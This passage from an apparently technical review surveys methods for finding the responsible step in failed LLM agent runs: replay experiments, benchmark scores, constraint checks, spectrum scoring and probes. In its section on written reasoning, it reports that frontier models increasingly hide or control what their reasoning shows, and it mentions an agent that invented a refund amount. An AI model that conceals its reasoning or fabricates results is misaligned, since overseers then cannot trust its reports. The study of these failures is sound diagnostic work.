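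Canale and Soulis selected persistent failures. The agent had to fail a task at least twice in three attempts, and unchanged replays from the first irreversible action could succeed at most one time in five. The agents were also small models. The researchers looked for similar failures by a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only three that recurred, from 210 first attempts at 70 tasks. Even in those three cases, the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of unchanged replays. As agents become more reliable, a second attempt may fix a larger share of their remaining failures, which would make it harder to show that any particular change helped.

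### Testing a guess about the responsible step

A developer who reads a trace usually forms a guess, such as "the orchestrator sent the web agent to the wrong page". *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns such guesses into tests automatically. One language model divides the failed run into sections, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each section, it guesses which agent and step were responsible and explains why. Another prompt converts the guess into an edit, either to the plan or to the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. DoVer restores the run to the point where the edit applies, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

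DoVer counts a guess as confirmed if at least two of the three edited runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make clear progress towards the solution, it counts the guess as partly confirmed. If at least two follow the edit without making such progress, it counts the guess as refuted. All other results are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction.

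| Source of the failed runs | Edited runs that succeeded | Guesses confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (research questions of mixed difficulty) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA (easiest level) | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a fourth set, GSMPlus, which consists of mathematics problems, 49.0% of the edited runs succeeded.

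One refuted guess was that a web agent had failed to find a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the agent needed a link at the bottom of a news article. The edited instruction was sensible, but the agent had no tool for jumping to the end of a page and scrolled down only one screen. Failed edits in three inconclusive cases led Ma and colleagues to features missing from the ordinary code. After they added a tool for jumping to the end of a page and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve all three.

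DoVer has no control in which the run continues from the same point without an edit. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) ran this control on similar systems in *MASIF*. They restored failed runs to steps that contained a local mistake, then continued the runs both with the original step and with a corrected one. They used seven setups, with 50 failed runs in each.

| System and questions | Rescued with the original step | Rescued with a corrected step |
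| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The gains in the first four rows are too large to attribute to chance. The differences in the last three are not.

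DoVer's 49.0% on GSMPlus also came from a MathChat system, so luck could explain most of it. The two studies used different failed runs and partly different models, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. For Magentic-One on GAIA, unchanged replays rescued only 2.7% of runs, so luck is a much less likely explanation for DoVer's 17.6% and 27.5%. The rate of lucky rescues ranged from 1% to 42% across these systems, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

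### How many runs it takes to confirm a fix

Suppose an unchanged replay of the archive system's failed run gives the right date, 1968, 20% of the time. The developer edits the writer's prompt, replays the run once and gets 1968. A useless edit would have produced this result one time in five. If the developer initially thought the edit was equally likely to do nothing or to raise the success rate to 40%, this one success should raise their confidence that the edit helped from 50% to only 67%.

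A useless edit is more likely to succeed by luck if it gets several attempts. With three attempts, it has a 49% chance of at least one success. DoVer's stricter rule requires two successes in three, which a useless edit would achieve about 10% of the time. But a developer who tests four useless edits this way has a 36% chance of "confirming" at least one.

A proper test compares a set of edited replays with a set of unchanged ones. If p is the success rate without the edit and q the rate with it, the number of runs needed in each set is roughly:

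runs in each set ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm when the edit does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. For rates of 20% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 runs in each set and 160 in total.

| Success rate without the edit | Success rate with the edit | Runs needed in each set |
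| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60% | about 20 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 42.1% | 49.4% | about 730 |

The last row uses the MathChat rates on GSMPlus from *MASIF* and shows why 50 failed runs were too few to tell whether the corrections helped in that case. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, and the same unchanged runs can be compared with every edit to a given step.

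Five runs with the change and five without, as in *ReplayRCA*, are usually too few to draw a conclusion about a single failure. In one of its cases, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and confirm this by email. The run failed only because of the email. Seven diagnosing models each rewrote the email, and each rewrite led to five successes out of five, compared with one out of five for the original. By a standard test, an edit with no effect would produce a gap this large in either direction about 5% of the time. Two other models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which led to three successes out of five, compared with none without the change. A gap that large would appear by chance about 17% of the time.

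Another model changed the refund amount just before the email. None of the five runs with this change succeeded, compared with three of the five unchanged runs. These counts alone are again weak evidence, but here the developer can also check the shop's records. The original refund was correct to the cent, so the edit introduced a new error.

Averages over many failures are more reliable than the result for a single failure. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 runs a second time, its average effect was 33.5 points, compared with 37.1 the first time. But for individual runs, the effect changed by 21 points on average, and the model chose the same step only 74% of the time. A developer can therefore learn fairly quickly whether a debugging method works in general but still be unsure about a particular failure.

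### What a rescued run shows about the fault

Even with enough runs, a successful edit doesn't necessarily show what went wrong, because it may supply the answer. If a developer tells the archive system's writer that the bridge opened in the late 1960s, the writer will probably choose 1968, whatever caused the original mistake. DoVer's prompt for generating edits includes the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it, but an edit can still steer the agents towards the right source without revealing the answer. In *MASIF*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrected steps for agents that ran on weaker models. On a multiple-choice question, a corrected step may solve the problem for them.

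Canale and Soulis reduced this risk by removing explanations from the replacement actions, so that a diagnosing model could not pass the agent a plan in them. The rewritten email still did the agent's work for it. That run succeeded, but the agent would be just as likely to write an inadequate email for the next customer.

Other replacements were more informative because they only made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order. These raised the success rate by 41.1 points on average, nearly as much as redoing the faulty action directly, which raised it by 46.5. In 17 of the 33 failures that involved images, the agent had never opened an attachment. Models that couldn't process images diagnosed these 33 failures about as well as models that could, since the repair was often to tell the agent to look at the image. A developer can turn that finding into a general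 instruction and test it on new tasks.

An edit may also help because it contains advice that would be useful on any task. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested this on agents that write code to control robots. Agents recovered about as often with fixed advice, or with feedback taken from other failures, as with feedback chosen for their type of failure. Giving the advice from the start led to a similar overall success rate and used fewer tokens per solved task. SymTrace's guidance could work partly in this way, which Luan and colleagues could test by giving agents the guidance written for a different failure. If it worked equally well, developers should add it to the standard prompt, but they would have learned little about why any particular run failed.

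Some edits make a failed run succeed without fixing the fault. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same run succeed. In one case, a web agent kept scrolling through an archive of astronomy pictures without finding the right entry. The successful edit told it to search by date and keyword instead. This improved the plan but does not explain why the agent kept missing entries while scrolling, a problem that could return on a site with no search function. Canale and Soulis likewise say that an effective change need not be at the earliest cause of a failure. This may not matter to a developer who only needs the task to succeed.

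An unsuccessful edit also doesn't prove that the guess was wrong. The agent may lack a necessary tool, as with the article it couldn't scroll through. The run may also contain a second, later error, as in the earlier example of the two wrong bridge dates. All of these methods change one step at a time, so they would miss such a pair.

Most failures in these experiments remained unrepaired, about 80% with SymTrace's best method and between half and four-fifths of the edited runs with DoVer. Some of them could still be traced to a fault. In one failure that Luan and colleagues describe in detail, the task was to calculate a refund from a shop's order history. The agent tried to open the placeholder "\_\_SHOPPING\_\_" because nothing had replaced it with the shop's real web address. It added "https://", failed again and then invented an amount. No advice to the agent could have given it access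 to the orders, but a developer could find the configuration fault in the trace and correct it in minutes.

### Reducing the cost of replay

If the suspected fault is in ordinary code, replay can take almost no computation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that returns most of a recorded run from storage and executes only the parts a developer has changed. In one example, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool and replays the incident. The trading tool receives the same mistaken order from the recording, and the test passes if the tool refuses it. The developer can then run this test after every future change to the code.

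The trading tool itself has to run during the test. If the replay also returned the tool's recorded result, the test would fail whether or not the developer had added the limit. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in their six incidents. Their tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, but could not detect 110 of the others because those changes made no difference for the one input in the recording. The incidents were small and the model's replies were simulated, so the results show that the method works but not how often it would help in practice. The method is still close to the classical debugging routine.

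Finding a responsible step in an agent's run takes far more computation. A developer who tries three possible changes at each of 50 steps, with ten replays of each, needs 1,500 replays, and ten replays can reveal only large effects. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict the results without running the replays. They measured the effect of removing individual events from a large collection of traces, then trained a small statistical model to predict these effects from features of each event, such as how many others depended on it, whether it wrote to memory and how uncertain the agent seemed.

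On kinds of trace absent from the training data, the predictor's top five choices included 93% of the events with large effects. Choosing five events at random found about 45%, and a method that used about 12 replays per trace found 91%. The predictor takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The replays used for training were deterministic, so one replay was enough to measure an effect. Most of the traces came from converted question sets rather than working agent systems. On traces from a live agent running a very small model, the predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.55. The training data also recorded the effect of removing an event, which may differ from the effect of correcting it. A developer could use the predictor to choose five steps out of 50 to investigate, but would still need dozens of replays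 at each to confirm a moderate effect.

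## Tests of whether people and models can find the responsible step

Replaying each step dozens of times is practical only if there are few steps to test. Developers usually choose those steps by reading the trace or asking a language model to read it. To test how well this works, researchers ask experts to label the responsible step in a collection of failed runs, then count how often a model names the same step. The results mean little if the experts disagree about which step was responsible.

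### How far experts agree

Chen and colleagues call their collection of 220 failed runs TraceElephant. Three people with experience of debugging multi-agent systems labelled the runs, at first independently, and then discussed the uncertain cases. The researchers measured agreement in the first round with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

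Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Two people choosing at random from twenty or more steps would almost always disagree, so 0.64 suggests that pairs of annotators named different steps about a third of the time, if the calculation counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Chen and colleagues divided the runs among the annotators and don't report how many runs had more than one annotator, so these figures may come from a small sample.

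Luan and colleagues also had three annotators label the failures on which they tested SymTrace, and all three chose the same step in 73.88% of runs. Most of the marked steps had only two or three recorded events before them, which left less room for disagreement than in a long run.

Agreement was much lower in MP-Bench, a collection by In and colleagues, who argue that a failure often has several valid attributions. Three experts, with experience ranging from five to more than ten years, each labelled all 289 runs, which took about 115 hours per person. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a mistake, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

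Those cases are individual steps, not whole runs, and the instructions explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues asked for one step per run, chosen by a shared rule. In and colleagues gave no such rule and asked the experts to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same mistake. Suppose two experts agree that step 5 ruined a run, but one also marks steps 9 and 13 and the other also marks steps 17 and 21. They disagree on four of the five marked steps, although they would have given the same answer if asked for the decisive one.

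Long runs give experts many chances to differ in this way. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every failure in a run before choosing the critical one, defined as the first from which the agent never recovers. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, the annotators found 295 failures, almost seven per run.

| Collection | What the annotators looked for | Agreement |
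| --- | --- | --- |
| TraceElephant | The step where failure became inevitable, allowing for components meant to catch mistakes | Alpha of 0.64 for the step |
| SymTrace's failures | The earliest step that someone could have corrected | All three agreed in 73.88% of runs |
| AgentRx | The first failure without recovery, and its category | Kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs |
| MP-Bench | Every incorrect action | All three agreed on 16.2% of marked steps |

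Kappa is a measure similar to alpha. Barke and colleagues present their kappa as evidence that annotators used the nine failure categories consistently, but they don't make clear whether it also covers the choice of step.

Analysts in MP-Bench sometimes find fault with different steps because they disagree about what the agents should have done. In and colleagues describe a task on which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. A rule for choosing the decisive step can't settle that disagreement, since nobody specified the right strategy.

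Annotators who agree within a team may also still disagree with another team. In one Magentic-One run, a web agent failed to open some documents, and annotators for an earlier collection blamed its step 3. Barke and colleagues' annotators blamed step 33. The coordinating agent had recovered from the early problem by switching to a file agent, which downloaded a paper but later tried to read it from an invented location. Both labels are reasonable, but a model that names step 33 would be marked wrong in one collection and right in the other.

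None of these researchers had the same people label the same runs under both kinds of instruction, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the instructions. The TraceElephant and SymTrace figures are more relevant to a developer, and they suggest that experts who share a rule usually, but far from always, pick the same step.

### Scores on Who&When

The earlier collection in that example was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 are runs of at most ten steps by automatically assembled teams of agents. The other 58 are runs of Magentic-One, many of them much longer. Three experts settled on one responsible agent and one step for each run.

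Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three kinds of prompt. In the first, they supplied the whole run at once. In the second, they revealed it step by step and asked each time whether the decisive error had occurred. In the third, they asked which half of the run contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores beside those of random guessing. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) published scores for much newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

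| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 16.6% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt, given the task's correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
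| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |

In 2025, GPT-4o was good at naming the agent responsible for a failure but hardly better than chance at naming the responsible step. The newer models are clearly better at both.

The new percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. If so, Opus 5 named the right step in 32 of the 63 short runs and 10 of the 28 long ones. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 39% to 63% for short runs and 21% to 54% for long ones. For naming the right agent, the intervals are 54% to 77% for short runs and 64% to 92% for long ones. These results are not enough to tell which of the three newer models is best, and Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long runs is a single run.

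In Zheng and colleagues' table, the weakest of the five commercial models found the right step in 25% of long runs, while the best of seven small open models found it in 10.7%. These results seem to contradict their description of the commercial models' lead on long runs as modest, and their conclusion that making models larger is not enough. Some of the improvement since 2025 may have come from newer models seeing the labels in training, since the labels have been public for more than a year.

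Even so, a developer who relies on one answer from one of these models will start at the wrong step about half the time on a short run and more often on a long one. The responsible agent is easier to identify, but an agent may act many times during a long run, so knowing which agent it was can still leave many steps to check.

### What the trace has to contain

Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. After reconstructing some of the missing inputs, Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. In the archive system, a trace of outputs would show that the writer answered "1931", but without the three passages in its input, a developer couldn't tell whether the writer had copied the date from one of them or made it up.

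For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a recorder between the agents and their language models to capture every request in full. They also saved each system's code and settings. Its 220 failures come from Magentic-One, from a system that assembles a new team for each task, and from a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components.

They then hid parts of this information from GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps as it worked and had the correct answer to each task.

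| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus re-execution | 67% | 33% |

The inputs alone added 6 points to step accuracy and the system description alone added 2, but together they added 13. A plausible reason is that the inputs show what information a component had, the description shows what it was supposed to do, and deciding whether it made a mistake often requires both. GPT-4o is an old model, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the comparison is still informative because every row uses the same model.

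Re-execution works like the replay experiments described earlier, but with a shorter test. The model names up to three suspicious steps and predicts what a correct version of each would produce. The system replays the run to a suspicious step, adds guidance to its input and continues for three more steps. If the behaviour matches the prediction, the model has better evidence that it found the right step. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because longer continuations added unrelated variation, so the test doesn't show whether the task would have succeeded. Re-execution raised step accuracy by 3 points, or about seven runs in 220. Full inputs therefore helped much more than this form of re-execution, and recording them adds little overhead.

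Models also found late mistakes more easily than early ones. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% when the responsible step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of that system's responsible steps come early, when an agent splits up the task or assigns the work. A bad plan may look sensible until much later, whereas a late mistake often leaves an error message or a visible contradiction.

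### Checking each step against constraints

Barke and colleagues' method, AgentRx, checks for contradictions throughout a run before a model decides which step was responsible. Suppose a shop's AI assistant looks up a product and tells the customer there are 11 T-shirts to choose from. A constraint for this step requires the number to match the shop's data. A short program recounts the available shirts, finds a different number, and records the step with the evidence.

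A language model writes the constraints. Some apply to every run, and the model derives them from the descriptions of the tools and from any written policy, such as a rule that the customer must confirm before the agent cancels an order. The model writes others during the analysis of a particular run, using the task and the steps so far. Each constraint has two parts:

- a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies to a step (for example, "the agent is about to cancel an order")
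- an assertion, which must then hold ("the customer has explicitly agreed")

Ordinary code checks exact conditions, such as counts and missing fields. A language model checks conditions that require reading, such as whether a customer agreed. In the published example of such a check, unclear evidence counts as a pass.

A run can break a constraint without failing because of it. In one annotated shop run, the assistant gave out product details at step 3 without checking the customer's identity, then miscounted the T-shirts at step 7. A complete log would contain both errors. Another language model, the judge, therefore reads the whole run along with the log and a checklist of questions about each type of failure. It identifies the critical step and the type of failure, and may disregard a violation that seems unimportant.

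Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% in finding the step over a method from Who&When. However, they combine the best-scoring variants for different groups of runs, and for one group the best variant didn't use the log of violations. A stricter comparison uses the same judge, GPT-5, throughout and adds both the log and the checklist in every group.

| Source of the failed runs | Number of runs | Right step, judge alone | Right step, with log and checklist |
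| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (customer service for a shop) | 39 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Flash (incidents in cloud services) | 42 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Across all 170 runs, the extra evidence raised accuracy from about 49% to 54%, or by about nine runs. Scores on Flash are high partly because its runs are short, with a median of three steps. On Magentic-One, the extra evidence also brought wrong answers closer to the labelled step, reducing the average distance from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

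Constraints work best when there is something definite to compare. In τ-bench, adding the log raised the judge's accuracy in recognising misread tool results from 67% to 100%. But the most common category, a third of the failures, was requests that lacked necessary information, and the judge never identified this category, with or without the log. In one of these runs, the task called for a black lamp without specifying which of several. The annotators attributed the failure to the simulated user, so fixing it would mean rewriting the test rather than the agent. A method that derives its rules from the instructions will have trouble detecting that they are incomplete.

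Entries in the log can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned the rest of the run as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. The judge focused on step 51, where a safety filter did block the agent, but this happened long after the decisive mistake.

A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all the run-specific constraints at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. That is very little compared with the value of the 20 minutes or more that a person needed. The log may be more useful to a developer than the judge's answer, because anyone can check it, for example by recounting the T-shirts.

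### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS, by Ge and colleagues, adapts spectrum-based fault localization to agents. It records events rather than the lines of code that each test runs. Each event consists of an agent, its action and the resulting state, such as "the web agent searched and got pages about the wrong paper".

It reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model converts each log into a list of events and groups those that mean the same thing, since agents rarely use exactly the same words twice. FAMAS then gives each event a basic score:

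basic score = ½ × (failing runs with the event ÷ all failing runs + failing runs with the event ÷ all runs with the event)

An event that occurs in every failing run and no successful one scores 1. FAMAS multiplies this by three more factors:

final score = basic score × (1 + the event's share of the agent's actions) × (1 + the share of the agent's runs that contain the event) × repetition factor

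The repetition factor is 1 if the event happened once in the original failed run. At the usual setting it is about 7.6 if the event happened twice, which normally puts a repeated event ahead of all those that happened once. Ge and colleagues reason that a system stuck in a bad state tends to keep trying the same thing. In their main example, an agent made a poor web search at step 3 and a similar one at step 21. (Repetition also lowers the basic score slightly, to limit the influence of routine actions such as planning.)

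Suppose the archive system answers the bridge question 21 times, including the original run, and fails 10 times. Each component acts once per run.

| Event | Failing runs with it | Successful runs with it | Basic score | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever returns the old-bridge passage | 9 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 0.83 | 2.04 |
| Writer uses the date from that passage | 9 of 10 | 0 of 11 | 0.95 | 1.94 |
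| Checker approves the draft | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 | 0.74 | 2.95 |

The writer has the highest basic score, but the checker has the highest final score, only because it never does anything but approve drafts. If the language model had treated "approves a draft with 1931" and "approves a draft with 1968" as separate events, the checker's score would have fallen and the retriever would have ranked first. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely the model groups events.

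On Who&When, FAMAS ranked the right event first in 54 of the 184 runs (29.3%) and identified the right agent in 106 (57.6%). It ranked the right event first more often in long runs (41.4%) than in short ones (23.8%). The basic score alone ranked the right event first in 39 runs, and most of the difference came from how the full formula treats repetition.

These figures are much better than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o had to name an exact step, whereas one FAMAS event can cover several. In the example with two poor searches, FAMAS doesn't have to choose between step 3 and step 21. This makes its task easier in long runs, where agents repeat themselves more. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of FAMAS or three similar methods, so they left all four out of their comparison.

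FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, mostly to rerun the task and process the logs. With five reruns, it found an average of 46 correct events, so a developer could save most of that time and lose only some of the accuracy. The method is least useful for a task that fails every time, because without successful runs for comparison, every event that always occurs gets a basic score of 1, whether or not it contributed to the failure.

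### Information that a model doesn't express

A model that names the wrong step may still have processed information that points to the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information in seven open models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the numerical settings adjusted in training). While a model reads a trace, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers took the list at the end of each step and trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

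score of a step = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, so that responsible steps score high and other steps score low. For a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best prompt for each model | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
| Linear probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |
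| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |

*Grafting* tries to get this information into the model's own answer. The researchers found one group of model parts that attended most to the responsible step in the training runs, and another group that strongly influenced the answer. On new runs, they identified the step that the first group attended to most and strengthened the signal for that step's number in the second group. This usually helped, although for Qwen 7B on long runs it raised accuracy only from 7.1% to 10.7%.

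Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probe and prompt a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The results show that a simple formula can extract useful information from the models' internal numbers, but two features of the experiment weaken the claim that the models already knew the answer.

The probe learned from labelled runs, while the prompted models had no examples, so the probe could have picked up regularities in the labels, such as which agents the annotators tended to blame. Chen and colleagues found that the responsible steps in Magentic-One come mostly near the start, with a similar pattern in Who&When, so a preference for early steps would by itself help on long runs. Training the same kind of formula on only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the probe's success comes from these regularities, but Zheng and colleagues don't report doing this. Grafting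 has the same weakness, because Zheng and colleagues used the labels to choose which parts of the model to read.

They also trained a separate probe at two points in every layer and don't explain how they chose which one to report. A model with 28 layers has 56 candidates. On 63 test runs, the best of 56 equally good and independent probes would score about 14 points too high by luck. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real effect would be smaller and couldn't easily account for the whole gap.

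The probe also needs access to a model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model don't have. This may matter little at present, because Opus 5 found the right step slightly more often with an ordinary prompt than any of these probes did. Whether large models have a similar gap is unknown.

### Whether one correct label is too strict

In and colleagues argue that models looked bad at failure attribution, including in the early scores on Who&When, because benchmarks accept only one answer, not because the models lack ability. They had each of six models analyze every MP-Bench run three times and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them. They then used nDCG to compare this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. A listed step earns more credit if more experts marked it and less if it comes further down the model's list. Dividing the total by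 the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Another language model graded its explanations as similar to the experts'.

This is good evidence that models find many of the steps experts object to, but weaker evidence about what caused the early scores, because In and colleagues changed the models, the runs and the measure at once. A direct test of the cause would score the same answers twice, once against a single label and once against everything the experts marked.

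The TraceElephant and SymTrace agreement figures suggest that two experts who share a rule name the same step between two-thirds and four-fifths of the time, so a model as good as an expert should score roughly that on a benchmark with one label per run. In and colleagues are therefore right that a perfect score is the wrong target. But GPT-4o named the right step in only 10% to 20% of all Who&When runs, depending on the prompt, and label disputes can't explain so large a shortfall. Newer models do far better on the same benchmark, still with one accepted answer per run, so much of the early weakness was probably a lack of ability. Opus 5's score of 51% on short runs is much closer to expert level, but its 36% on long runs probably still falls well short.

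The practical advice from In and colleagues is better supported than their explanation of the old scores. Combining one answer from each of three different models usually gave a better ranking than combining three answers from one model. On long runs, the best combination scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. A developer can treat the ranking as a shortlist, as programmers do with the ranked lines from spectrum-based fault localization, and replay the run from the few highest-ranked steps.

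Finding a step where a change helps is also a different skill from naming the step an expert would blame, so a suspected step can be useful without matching the human label. In the experiments by Canale and Soulis described earlier, models had no human label to match, yet the changes they proposed raised success rates considerably.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer reading a trace will naturally look there for the cause of a mistake. Suppose the archive system's writer chose 1931, and its written reasoning gives the explanation that the passage with that date had the most detail. That may be accurate, but the writer might have chosen the date because the passage came first, and then produced a plausible reason.

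Written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of what caused a failure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute was mainly concerned with whether people can oversee these systems, but a developer looking for the cause of a failure faces the same difficulty. A step may be at fault even if its reasoning shows no mistake, and a confident explanation may leave out what influenced the model. The institute doesn't recommend ignoring written reasoning, because other methods can't yet fully replace it.

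Chen and colleagues consider it more important for a trace to record everything a component received than to include the component's reasoning. With the full input, a developer can treat the writer's explanation as a guess and test it. If the level of detail in the old-bridge passage led to the wrong dates, shortening the passage should reduce their number over repeated replays. If the order of the passages was responsible, moving that passage to the end should reduce the number instead.

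## Bug records, collections of failed runs, and interviews with developers

Most of the failed runs in the previous sections came from benchmarks. Developers of open-source agent software provide another kind of evidence in their public records of reported problems (*issues*) and proposed code changes (*pull requests*). When a project closes an issue after accepting a pull request, the record often documents a complete diagnosis, including the failure, the fault behind it, and the edit that removed the fault.

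### Faults that developers found and fixed

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected bug records from 40 popular agent projects on GitHub. After keyword searches and some cleaning, they had 19,947 closed issues and accepted pull requests. GPT-4.1 then removed entries that did not seem to describe a fault, which left 13,602. The researchers analysed a random sample of 385 by hand and sorted the faults into 34 types. They list root causes for 361 of the faults.

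| Root cause | Faults | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatched data formats | 101 | 28.0% |
| Changed dependencies | 79 | 21.9% |
| Inconsistent handling of the agent's stored state | 51 | 14.1% |
| Changes in a model provider's interface | 42 | 11.6% |
| Errors that the code hid or failed to pass on | 29 | 8.0% |
| Seven other causes | 59 | 16.3% |

A *dependency* is outside software that a program needs in order to run. In one case, the agent framework crewAI could not be installed on Windows because it relied on a library that doesn't support Windows.

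A case from Haystack, a toolkit for building question-answering systems, shows what a format mismatch looks like. The system crashed while it was working out which part of a text a token came from. A function called `token_to_chars` normally returns two numbers, the positions where the token starts and ends. Some special tokens don't correspond to any text, and for these the function returns `None`, Python's word for "no value". The next piece of code expected two numbers and crashed. In simplified form, the faulty code looks like this:

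```
start, end = text.token_to_chars(i)
```

A minimal correction checks the result before using it:

```
span = text.token_to_chars(i)
if span is not None:
    start, end = span
```

Another case comes from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. AutoGen used a setting called `request_timeout` to limit how long it waited for a reply from OpenAI's models. OpenAI then released a new version of its request library that renamed the setting `timeout`. The new version rejected the old name, so agents' requests failed. A developer can correct the fault by changing the name, or avoid it by keeping the old version of the library.

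Both cases fit the classical debugging routine. The same input or setting triggers the failure every time, the error message shows where the fault is, and a small edit fixes it. Although both systems contain language models, neither fault involves a model's behavior.

Most of the faults in the sample also showed up as a crash, an error message or a failed installation. Of the 352 faults with a listed symptom, only 24 (6.8%) showed up as an agent behaving wrongly, for example by repeating steps, forgetting the conversation or, in one case, repeatedly giving replies that violated its role instructions. Such symptoms were also a weaker clue to the cause. A changed dependency caused 26 of the 28 failed installations, while the most common cause of wrong behavior, inconsistent handling of the agent's state, accounted for 12 of the 24 cases.

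Shah and colleagues conclude that failures in agent systems "differ fundamentally" from those in traditional software, but their own figures give this only limited support. Programmers have always dealt with incompatible formats, changed libraries and badly handled errors. A language model probably makes format mismatches more common, because its output can vary unexpectedly, but the mismatch in Haystack came from an ordinary function.

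The researchers also asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was in practice. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 developers said that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. This is good evidence that the taxonomy describes real problems, but little evidence of how common they are, because the developers did not rate frequency. Some developers described failures that the taxonomy hardly covers. One wrote that in many failures, "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Another said that coordination between agents caused bigger problems than individual tools did.

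### Bugs in the agents themselves

Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. A framework's maintainers will hear about crashes in their code but are less likely to hear that an archive system gave the wrong date for a bridge.

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, therefore studied people who build agents with these frameworks. They excluded the framework makers' own projects and collected 1,268 bugs from GitHub, the forums of the AI company Hugging Face, and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which supplied 951 of them.

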